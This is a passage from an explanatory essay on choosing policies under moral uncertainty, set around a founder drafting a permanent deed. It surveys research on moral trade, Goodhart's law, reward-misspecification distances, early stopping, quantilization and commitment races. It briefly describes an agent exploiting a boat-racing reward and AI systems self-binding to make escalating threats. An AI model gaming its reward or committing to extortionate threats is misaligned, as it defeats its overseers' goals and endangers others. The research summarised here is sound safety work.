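The objection has less force against the founder, who settles everything in one deed. He should bargain over the whole deed rather than clause by clause, so that a loss for V3 on the road can be traded for a gain on the river.

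### Values that a small share can satisfy

So far, each value has gained from any extra land. A *satiable* value gains a great deal from the first part of what it gets and almost nothing from the rest. Suppose V1 required only good homes for ten thousand people, which would take 10% of the valley, and V2 required only a university and some workshops, which would take another 10%. After a division by credence, V1 and V2 would both score 100 and have a combined 70% of the land to spare. Giving that land to V3 would raise its score from 10 to 80 without lowering the other two scores.

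Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies this idea to the long-term future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar division among one person's values. Everyday values, such as raising children and going to parties, would get the resources near Earth, and more exotic ones would get distant galaxies.

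Two values can also be compatible because the same resources serve both. In Forethought's example, a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom might agree on a society of people who are both blissful and wise. C is a modest example, since it scores 60 by V1 and 70 by V2 on the same land.

How well dividing the future works depends on how many of the values are satiable or compatible. Forethought expects little gain from trade between two values if each is fulfilled in proportion to the resources it receives and they require different uses of those resources. Similar values can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who both care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

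The founder's actual V1 belongs to this difficult group because it scores an outcome higher the more people live comfortably, with no upper limit. A value can also look satiable only because people are still poor. Forethought observes that people bargaining today might be content with goods they soon have enough of, but that once they were very rich, they might still want things they could never have enough of. A permanent deed should therefore not assume that ten thousand homes will always be enough.

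Will MacAskill, who wrote the essay with Fin Moorhouse, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade. So even an advocate of moral trade doesn't expect it to satisfy every value. Forethought claims that if nobody carries out destructive threats, the values most likely to go unsatisfied are those for which more resources are always better.

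Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines how much those values can gain from trade. When two of them start with equal shares, even a perfect joint design can at most double what each gets. The gains can be larger if many parties also care slightly about the same thing. For example, a million people might all value flourishing civilisations, but each value a private project a thousand times as much. If they all put their resources into flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

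With only three values, the founder can't expect anything like that. V1 already has 60% of the land, so its representative would agree to devote the whole valley to a shared good only if V1 valued that good at more than 60% of its favourite use. For V3, the threshold is only 10%. But real people have a reason to keep their land for their own projects and let others give up theirs for the shared good. The founder avoids this problem because he writes the whole deed himself.

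A second follow-up, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, considers how many people should share power over the future. It assumes that most people are easily satisfied, so the distant resources go to two rare groups, those with the right values and rivals who want the resources for something else. If the groups are equally common and equally wealthy, those with the right values get half of what remains on average. With few people in power, there may be nobody from either group, so adding people helps. But adding people also makes it more likely that someone will want to destroy everything. Given a rough guess at how rare such people are, adding people stops helping at around ten thousand.

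The founder faces a smaller version of this choice when he decides which values get a share. Including an unlikely value sacrifices little when the others are satiable, and it protects him if that value turns out to be right. But he should first check what someone acting on that value would do to the rest of the valley.

### Where division fails

Dividing the land works badly for a value that also prohibits things on other people's shares. If V3 prohibits ever damming the river, a wild meadow below the dam is hardly a tenth of what V3 requires. The proof that each value gets its share assumed that the score was proportional to land. That isn't true here, because building on nine tenths of the valley might be as bad by V3 as building on all of it.

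Kaczmarek and colleagues give a starker case. You can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man called George in front of it, which would kill him. You have a credence of 0.1 in a theory that says you should push him and 0.9 in one that says this would violate his rights. You can't push him one tenth of the way, and even if you could save one stranger by dangling his legs over the track, you would still violate his rights. A lottery could give each theory a chance of deciding that matches your credence in it, but few people would accept a one in ten chance of pushing George. Kaczmarek and colleagues think you shouldn't push him, which suggests that proportional shares are sometimes the wrong aim even when a lottery makes them possible.

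Other values need all of a resource. In a variation on a well-known puzzle about trapped miners, ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries are in another. There are enough bricks to block one shaft, which saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest. Splitting the bricks evenly between the shafts kills them all. Leaving both shafts open saves six giraffes and twelve canaries.

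| Action | Score if all animals count equally | Score if a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Half-block both | 0 | 0 |
| Leave both open | 18 | 9 |

Dividing the bricks is the worst action by both theories. Tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block scores an average of 15 by the first theory and 7.5 by the second. Leaving both shafts open scores 90% of the best possible by each theory, which beats the coin toss. So when a resource can't be divided, the founder should look for a compromise like this before resorting to a lottery.

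Some rules have to cover the whole valley, and these can make a share worthless. If V1's supporters write the safety code, they may ban the experiments that V2 needs its land for. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority could ban the goods a minority values most, and compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as banning the best experiences money can buy. A deed that divides the land must therefore also limit what the common rules can prohibit.

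Finally, if the founder appoints a steward to manage each share, the stewards can use their shares to threaten each other, which the values in his head can't do. V1's steward might threaten to dam the river above V3's land unless V3's steward gives up half the land. Forethought points out that extortion can take resources from people with the right values even if nobody carries out a threat, and that these people may be less willing to make threats themselves.

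Threats that people do carry out could do much more damage. If misery counts twenty times as much as comfort, deliberately causing misery on 5% of the land outweighs comfort on the other 95%. Forethought isn't sure that any legal system would both prevent such threats reliably and be acceptable to everyone. The founder could avoid the danger by putting the whole valley under one steward instructed to carry out the agreed mixture, but each value's share would then depend on that steward's honesty.

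## Limiting how hard the chosen values are pursued

Whichever rule the founder uses to weigh his values, other people will have to carry out the result, so he needs to write down what they should aim for. He will write down a *measure*, a simplified version of the value he has in mind. He might define comfort under V1 by the number of warm, dry homes and forget that people also want to get on with their neighbours. This omission hardly matters while the trustees are replacing leaky huts, but it matters much more if they are still maximising the number of homes two centuries later, after all the easy improvements have been made. Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

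### When maximising a measure does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot that maximises a measure of only some of them. The person always wants more of every feature, but all the features draw on the same scarce resources. The paper proves that if the robot's changes settle down, every feature missing from the measure ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could still increase the measure by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources to raise a feature that the measure includes.

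Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, which could be the founder's homes (x) and neighbourliness (y). The true value is x + y, and resources limit the settlement to combinations for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the trustees maximise homes alone and neighbourliness can't fall below 0, they end with 4.25 homes and no neighbourliness. If they had started with 3 of each, they would have lowered the total from 6 to 4.25.

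The loss grows if neighbourliness can turn into hatred. If its minimum is −100, the trustees will go all the way there to raise homes from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total will be about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. Maximising any measure that omits a feature eventually pushes the true value below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

- Any change to the world, if someone takes it far enough, becomes either impossible or worse than any given level of value.
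- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

The proof starts with any level of true value and the set of possible states that reach it. By the first condition, this set is bounded, so some state in it has the highest measure. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted feature and raise a measured one. The state with the highest measure overall is therefore outside the set, where the true value is below the chosen level.

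The first condition can fail. Suppose neighbourliness counts twice as much as homes, and one unit of either always uses the same amount of resources. Trustees who maximise neighbourliness alone then do no harm, because every trade of homes for neighbourliness is a gain.

Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that it explains why measures fail. Trustees who start with 2 of each feature and can't push neighbourliness below 0 end up better off, with 4.25 instead of 4, even though the first condition holds. The theorem only shows that they would do harm if the minimum were low enough. The first condition also excludes every value with a limit on how bad things can get, yet measures can fail for such values too. A founder who scores outcomes from 0 to 100 has such a limit, so he can take the theorem as a warning about the direction of change but not as a prediction of unlimited loss.

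The harm also depends on how large a measure's errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that maximising a measure is more likely to backfire when very large gaps between it and the goal are fairly common. Suppose the trustees compare a million plans. If the measure is never wrong by more than 5 points, the plan it ranks first will be nearly the best. But if it overrates one plan in 10,000 by 1,000 points, the hundred plans it ranks highest will all be ones it overrated.

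Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted feature at its present level, so that any gain on the measure is a real gain. Or the person could keep replacing the measure, each time choosing the features where extra resources would add the most value at that point. The second remedy makes each short step an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough. Combining the two makes the process converge on the best attainable state. But the founder can't replace the measure after signing, and he can't easily protect features he hasn't thought of.

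### How close a measure has to be

Even if a measure close enough to the right value would be safe, comparing the two score by score doesn't show how close they are, because the units are arbitrary. For example, a value that gives only tiny scores is numerically close to its own reverse.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances between reward functions that avoid this problem. The calculation has three stages:

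1. Remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. For example, one reward function may pay part of a reward early and deduct it later. Or it may shift rewards between the possible results of an act while keeping their average the same.
2. Divide each reward function by its size, so that units don't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise it limits the harm from above and below. If the trustees switch to a policy that the measure ranks at least as high as the old one, then:

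loss by the right value ÷ (best score − worst score) ≤ U × distance

Here U is a constant that depends on the environment. There is also always some switch of this kind with a loss of at least L × distance, where L is another positive constant. So the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

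*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) breaks the argument for the upper limit into lemmas. Suppose the measure gives every policy a score within 5 points of its true score. If the measure ranks a new policy at least as high as the old one, the new policy's true score can be at most 10 points lower, because the measure may underrate the old policy by up to 5 points and overrate the new one by up to 5.

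In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for an earlier method called EPIC. The distance was harder to estimate in a simulated task with continuous movement. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but the estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent functions, whose true distance is 0, compared with 1.7 for two opposite ones.

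To calculate the distance, the founder would need to know both functions, and he doesn't know the right value. He would also need to know how the valley responds to what people do, or at least be able to sample it. He could still compare several drafts of V1 that he finds equally faithful, and worry if they are far apart. A middling distance would not be reassuring, since on the 0-to-1 version described in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

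A small error in the rewards can also cause a large loss. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and after each success it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the measure gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there and never reaches the goal. Similarly, if a founder gives his trustees a little credit for roads because roads lead to comfortable towns, the trustees may fill the valley with roads instead of towns.

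### Stopping early

If the founder can bound how far his measure is from the right value, he can also work out when the trustees should stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each policy as a point in space, with coordinates that give how often it takes each action in each situation. The available policies form a solid with flat faces. A value is a direction in this space, and a policy's score rises as it moves in that direction. The distance between two values is the angle between their directions.

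Suppose the trustees start inside the solid and move in the direction of the measure. Both scores rise if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the right value. When the trustees reach a face, they have to turn and slide along it in whichever direction still raises the measure. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the right value, every further gain on the measure lowers the score on the right value. The danger grows as they go on because each new face turns them further from the measure's direction.

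If the founder knows that the angle between the two values is at most θ, a short calculation shows when to stop. Let φ be the angle between the trustees' path and the measure. The measure rises at cos φ times the rate it would have if they could move straight towards it. In the worst case, the right value is θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ to the path. The true score can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being at least sin θ. So the rule is:

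stop when the measure's rate of gain falls below sin θ × its unobstructed rate

If θ is 30 degrees, the trustees should stop once each further change to the settlement adds less than half of what it would add without constraints. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the best worst case when the rate of gain keeps falling along the path. They also bound the remaining regret. If one unit of distance is worth at most one point, the regret is at most the width of the solid minus the distance travelled × cos θ. With a width of 10, a distance of 6 and an angle of 30 degrees, the bound is about 4.8 points.

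They tested this on 30,400 combinations of simulated environments, reward functions and settings. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it, but agents using the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as continuing would lower the score on any value within the angle, even if it would raise the score on most of them.

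If the founder overestimates the angle, the trustees stop too soon. If he underestimates it, he may get no protection in the worst case. If he has no idea how good his measure is, he can't rule out an angle of 90 degrees, for which the rule is not to start.

### Choosing at random from the best familiar options

In *quantilization*, an agent ranks the options in a baseline by its measure, then picks one at random from the best fraction q. This requires a baseline, but no estimate of how far the measure is from the right value. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced Jessica Taylor's paper proposing quantilization as a safer alternative to maximising.

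Suppose the founder has the deeds of 1,000 earlier settlements and would consider it acceptably safe to copy one at random. He scores them by his measure and draws one at random from the best 100, so q is 0.1. Each of those 100 deeds now has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen instead of 1 in 1,000, so no deed is more than ten times as likely as before. Suppose one of the 1,000 would lead to famine. The chance of famine is then 1% if that deed is among the best 100 and zero otherwise, compared with 0.1% if he had drawn from all 1,000. If he signed the top-scoring deed instead, it could be the one that leads to famine.

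The general proof takes only a few lines:

1. Let p(a) be the baseline probability of option *a*, and c(a) any cost that is never negative. The baseline's expected cost is the sum of p(a) × c(a) over all options.
2. An option inside the best fraction now has probability p(a) ÷ q, and one outside it has probability 0. (An option on the boundary gets something in between.) No probability exceeds p(a) ÷ q.
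3. Since no cost is negative, the new expected cost is at most the sum of (p(a) ÷ q) × c(a), which is 1/q times the baseline's expected cost.

The limit applies even if nobody knows what the harm is. It could be a harm under V3 or under a value that nobody has thought of, so the founder needs neither credences nor a complete list of values. But the limit is useful only for harms that are rare or small in the baseline. If earlier settlements lost an average of 70 points out of 100 by V3, the limit for the new one is 700 points, which rules nothing out because it can't lose more than 100.

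Among rules that guarantee this protection against every possible cost, quantilization also gets the highest measured score. If a rule made some option more than 1/q times as likely as in the baseline, the guarantee would fail for a cost that falls on that option alone. So the rule can multiply each probability by at most 1/q, and it scores highest by applying that full increase to the highest-ranked options until their probabilities add up to 1. *When to use quantilization* points out that penalizing an agent for unusual options isn't a substitute. The agent will usually still settle on one option, and that option may carry all of the hidden cost.

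The founder can choose q by weighing the two effects. Suppose the measured scores of the 1,000 deeds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, one of the deeds causes a famine, and a famine is as bad as losing 500 points. The average hidden loss is then 0.5 points per deed.

| Fraction q | Average measured score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy at random) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
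| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 (sign the top deed) | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best choice here is 0.1. If the average hidden cost were 50 instead of 0.5, the best choice would be to copy at random.

He can get the same protection by drawing ten deeds at random and signing the one he likes best, without ranking them all. Any particular deed is at most ten times as likely to appear among ten draws as in one. His average measured score would be about 91 instead of 95.

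### When some of the scores are wrong

Everitt and colleagues, who proved that an agent with wholly untrustworthy readings can't do much better than halfway, also showed how quantilization helps when most readings are right. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reading above some threshold, and stays there. They assume that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, that only a small share of states give false readings, and that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

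With a threshold of δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states qualify. If a share s of all states are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most s ÷ (1 − δ). Otherwise its true reward is at least δ. The best threshold is 1 − √s, which gives:

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √s)²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises its readings can have a regret close to 1. Randomness helps this much because a maximising agent seeks out the states with inflated readings. But the kind of randomness matters, because an agent that usually maximises and sometimes acts at random will still spend most of its time in a corrupt state if most of its actions lead there.

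The researchers also ran the agents on a board of 25 tiles. One tile had a false reading of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Standard learning agent | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
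| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The standard agent got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better, though their results varied widely between runs. For one corrupt tile in 25, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8, which did worst with only one goal. The formula assumes that at least a fifth of the tiles are worth 0.8 or more, but only 16% were, even with four goals.

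The guarantee is much weaker when an agent can't stay in one good state and has to keep moving. Drawing at random from the best policies may not help at all, because they may all get their high scores from the same corrupt state. The founder should check his best 100 deeds for this problem. If they all rank highly because the measure overrates one kind of irrigation, picking among them at random won't protect him.

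### Aiming for a set level

The founder could also tell his trustees not to maximise anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent with an *aspiration*, a set of expected totals on several criteria that its user would find acceptable. The method works backwards from the end to find which totals are feasible from each situation. The agent then chooses each action and sets an aspiration for every situation that might follow, so that the totals are acceptable on average.

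For example, the founder might ask for between 55 and 70 by V1, between 50 and 75 by V2 and at least 30 by V3. Policy C, with 60, 70 and 40, meets all three requirements. If the east bank is equally likely to flood or stay dry, the trustees could aim for 50 by V1 after a flood and 70 otherwise, and still average 60.

An aspiration removes the pressure to make increasingly bad trades for shrinking gains. A reader commenting on *When to use quantilization* compares such limits to pass/fail grading for teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Good teachers who expect to pass have little reason to teach to the test, although bad teachers still have a reason to.

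But the guarantee covers only expected totals on the listed criteria. The average by V1 can be 60 even with a 40% chance of 0. The trustees could also reach exactly 60 in a way that poisons the river, if the river isn't on the list. The founder can reduce this risk by combining the two methods, drawing at random from the earlier deeds that meet his aspiration. If a tenth of the earlier deeds meet it, no deed becomes more than ten times as likely as in the baseline, so the proof for quantilization applies.

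### Whether the founder has a baseline

Quantilization multiplies the baseline's harms by a known factor, so the founder needs to know how large those harms are. It is reasonable to expect that knowledge for stoves or building codes, but few people have written permanent instructions for a whole society, and nobody has seen how such instructions turn out in the end.

Suppose he has found 30 comparable settlements, and none ended in disaster. Even if the true rate of disaster were almost 10%, he would have a one in twenty chance of finding no disasters among them. With q at 0.1, he can then guarantee, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of disaster is below about 100%. To bring that down to 1% with the same confidence, he would need about 3,000 settlements with no disasters.

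Earlier settlements may also have been tolerable because later generations could repair the damage, so a deed that copies their rules but forbids amendments isn't a draw from the same baseline. The founder could limit quantilization to clauses with a long record, such as those on water and building, but most of the danger probably comes from making the deed permanent.

Even with plenty of records, another difficulty remains because the proof treats hidden effects as costs that are never negative, while ordinary acts may also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the earlier deeds did 1,000 points of unseen good in the long run and half did 1,000 points of unseen harm. Copying deeds at random would be harmless on average, but the best 100 by the founder's measure might all be harmful, because nothing ensures that his measure selects good and harmful deeds equally. The theorem would still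 be true, but the average baseline harm, counted without the benefits, is 500 points. The theorem's limit is ten times that, or 5,000 points, which gives no protection when no deed does more than 1,000 points of harm.

*When to use quantilization* works out which rule gives the best guarantee under different assumptions about hidden effects:

| Hidden effects | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
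| Only harmful, and small on average in the baseline | Quantilize, or copy at random if the measured scores hardly differ |
| Harm has a limit, benefits have none | Maximise the measure, or copy at random if the limit is high |
| Neither harm nor benefit has a limit | Copy the baseline at random |

The founder's deed seems closest to the last row, since it will affect everything that happens in the valley forever. If so, he gets a guarantee only by copying others, and he may have nobody suitable to copy. Quantilization is better suited to tasks with limited effects, where a modest improvement on ordinary practice is enough. It is an open question whether any important task is like that.

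### Repeated use

The tenfold limit applies to a single draw. If the trustees drew a new plan every year, with a 1% chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be 63%. Under random copying, at 0.1% a year, it would be about 10%.

Separate draws can do more damage than a single draw when harm comes from a combination of clauses. Suppose disaster follows only if a deed allows both private armies and secret courts. Of earlier deeds, one in 100 allows private armies and, independently, one in 100 allows secret courts, so one in 10,000 allows both. If the founder quantilizes the two clauses separately with q at 0.1, each could become ten times as likely, and the combination a hundred times as likely. If disaster required a combination of ten clauses, that combination could become ten billion times as likely.

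He can avoid this by ranking and drawing whole deeds, which keeps the factor at ten for every combination. This is easier for him, because he signs only once, than for an agent that acts every day, which would have to draw a complete policy at the start and stick to it. If the agent draws a new action each time, the tenfold limit on its total expected harm holds only if that total is the sum of the harms from each act, which is hard to be sure of.

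### What restraint gives up

A founder who quantilizes will rarely choose anything unusual, however good it is. If only one earlier deed in 10,000 resembled C, a q of 0.1 would give a design like it at most a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen. A design with no precedent would have no chance. This is a serious loss if the best futures look nothing like the past.

Part of the loss may not be real, because the highest measured scores are also the most suspicious. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets, and scored only about 20% more than a boat that won the race. An agent willing to give up that 20% could have chosen from many strategies, most of which involved racing.

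The founder could also add C to the baseline himself. If he replaces 1% of the baseline with C, then C has up to a 10% chance of winning the draw, and the expected harm from any hidden flaw in C is also up to ten times what it would be under the baseline. He should do this only if he would be willing to take a 1% chance on C without the protection. The theorem can't determine how much novelty to allow, so he has to decide.

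The founder will also be tempted to lower q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering it seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the earlier table, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the measured score from 95 to 99.5, but the founder can't see that the guarantee has fallen from 90 to 49.5. An agent that quantilizes also has no special reason to make its successors quantilize. If the deed lets the trustees write their own rules, the founder therefore has to require that they draw those rules in the same way, and count each new draw as a further use.

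## Committing when other agents are also choosing

So far, a policy's score under each value has not depended on what anyone else did. That changes if other people can see the deed and respond to it. Suppose a neighbour upstream is also about to sign a permanent deed, and both deeds must specify what to do about a meadow between the two settlements.

### What the founder can secure alone

Each side's guards can either demand the meadow or defend only the land they already hold. The table gives the founder's payoff first. The numbers come from an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), in which two countries both want a desert with oil under it.

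| | Neighbour demands | Neighbour refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Founder demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Founder refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player's *security level* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, no matter what the others do. The founder may end up with −3 if he demands, but he gets at least 0 if he refrains. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if he demands with probability p and the neighbour demands too, he averages −3p. His security level is therefore 0. This is maximin again, with the neighbour in place of the adversary who picked the value.

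The payoffs measure only one value, say V1. Judged by V3, his best choice might be to occupy the meadow himself and keep it wild. An agent that is unsure of its values has a separate security level for each of them, and a policy that guarantees the security level for one value may not guarantee it for another.

Players who can bind themselves may do much better than this, but theory doesn't determine how much. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe folk theorems showing that, with suitable commitments, any feasible combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least their security level. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. So the founder could end up with 2, 1 or 0, and each side has a reason to try to commit first.

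### The race to commit

If the neighbour learns that the founder's deed demands the meadow and that nobody can change it, her best reply is to refrain, since 0 is better than −3. The founder then gets 2. If she signs such a deed first, he gets 0. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. The post is about agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not how a situation arose. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to credible threats themselves.

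An agent commits "first" here if its rival learns of the commitment while still free to respond, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. An agent that keeps studying its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, and its best reply is then to yield. It therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much, even about which commitments are wise.

Suppose the neighbour has probability c of signing a demand before she hears about the founder's. If the founder signs a demand now, he averages 2(1 − c) − 3c, or 2 − 5c. If he refrains, and she also refrains unless she has already signed, he averages 1 − c. Demanding is therefore better for him whenever c is below one quarter. But the neighbour can do the same calculation, and if each thinks the other's probability of signing early is below one quarter, both sign and get −3.

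*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) gives a similar example. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, before either can check what the other has done.

Wanting only a fair share doesn't prevent this. Suppose the founder and the neighbour could agree on a plan that gives each of them 60, one that gives him 50 and her 100, or any mixture of the two. Both get 0 if they fail to agree. One standard of fairness, the Nash solution, gives him 50 and her 100. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could get, which is about 53 for him and 88 for her. If each has sworn to fight anyone who offers less than a fair share, and he uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard while she uses the Nash standard, they will fight over a difference of about 3 points for him and 12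 for her. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that end up at war in this way.

Kokotajlo argues that an AI system might bind itself for life by altering its own code, which people find hard to do, so the fact that people rarely carry out ruinous threats may not hold for AI. He doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is a big one, but nobody seems to have a reliable solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent should not simulate its rival until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

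The founder's earlier estimate of the losses from delay left out the neighbour. If the neighbour might sign first, waiting also puts the meadow at risk. This gives the founder a reason to settle the clause about the meadow quickly, but not the rest of the deed.

### Leaving room for what he overlooked

An agent is *updateless* if it keeps to the policy that looked best at first, even when it later learns something that makes another act look better. This helps against opponents who can predict it. But an agent that commits early has probably overlooked something. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what the agent should do when it discovers what it overlooked.

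In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly. If she would swerve when he dares, he dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, he swerves, and she gets 0. She therefore commits to daring. She hasn't considered that the driver might be crazy and dare whatever she does, in which case they crash and she gets −10. If the probability of a crazy driver is p by her estimate, daring gets −10p on average and swerving gets −1, so daring is better only if p is below one tenth.

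Now Alice sees the other driver dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy driver at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best then. If that probability is 20%, daring would have averaged −2, so she swerves. If it is 5%, daring would have averaged −0.5, so she keeps going. She then crashes, because only a crazy driver would dare against that policy. So being open-minded doesn't let her back out whenever a commitment turns out badly.

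Revising her plan does let others exploit her. Suppose her answer would be 20%. A normal driver who can predict this may dare just to make her think of crazy drivers, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Alice could avoid this by refusing to revise her plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but that policy averages −2 by her own revised credences. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always have both protection from such exploitation and the policy that is best from the outset, and they would rather give up the protection. A reader commenting on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses value. The reply was that an open-minded agent loses none in expectation, once its credences include the possibility it had missed.

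The founder could add a clause telling his trustees that, if they discover a possibility he overlooked, they should do what he would have instructed had he known of it. This would help if he had never considered that the neighbour's deed might already be in force, but it can't undo what the trustees have already done. Macé and colleagues also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values, and the founder has most reason to fear overlooking something about his own values.

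### How long to think first

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes that the agent think briefly and then fix a policy that determines how it will use the results of much longer thinking. If the longer thinking takes n steps, the brief thinking takes f(n) steps, where f might be the logarithm. For example, if n is a million and f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent would choose its policy after about 20 steps.

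Newcomb's problem shows why an agent can do better by fixing its policy early. The agent may take a closed box, or both that box and an open one that contains a little money. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Suppose the agent can think for longer than the predictor. If the agent works out what is in the closed box before choosing, taking both will look better whatever the contents, and the predictor, expecting this, will have left the closed box empty. If the agent fixes its policy before it can work out the contents, it chooses to take only the closed box and finds the money there.

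The founder is in a similar position with threats. If he decides how to respond only after studying what the neighbour has threatened, he may find it best to give in, which gives her a reason to threaten him. If he fixes his response beforehand and she knows it, she has less reason to.

An agent that fixes its policy very early does so with poor beliefs, while one that waits may learn the very information it needed to ignore. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. Martín Soto, commenting on Demski's post, argues that there can be no general answer, because an agent can't know which information to ignore unless it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its starting beliefs. Adding more stages between the brief thinking and the long thinking doesn't remove the trade-off. The founder has to judge case by case. He can probably settle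 his answer to extortion early, since people have long experience of it, but he has no comparable experience of how one permanent deed will interact with another.

### An agreement that needs no forecast

Both sides would like to avoid a fight over the meadow. They could toss a coin for it, which would give each of them 1 on average. But if the founder is convinced that the neighbour will back down, he expects to get 2, so he refuses the toss. She may refuse too, equally convinced that he will back down.

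A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this disagreement. It is a set of instructions to representatives that leaves every party at least as well off as the default would have, however the representatives would have played the default. Suppose each side lets a steward handle its claim to the meadow, and by default the steward does whatever seems best for that side. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's full game, the stewards can also leave their guards at home. A side with guards gains 5 against a side without them, which loses 5, so by default both stewards bring guards. If neither does, both sides can demand the meadow without a war, and each gets 1.

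The two deeds can use this in three steps:

1. Each deed forbids its steward to arm, provided that the other deed does the same.
2. Each deed makes its steward treat two unarmed demands as being as bad as war, for example by cutting the steward's pay.
3. The stewards now face the same numbers as in the armed game, so they should make the same choices.

| Stewards' choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the new deeds |
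|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the founder's demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the neighbour's demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither steward does worse in any row under the new deeds. If each would have demanded the meadow a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the new deeds raise each steward's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The stewards can see that the arrangement is safe without knowing or agreeing on that figure.

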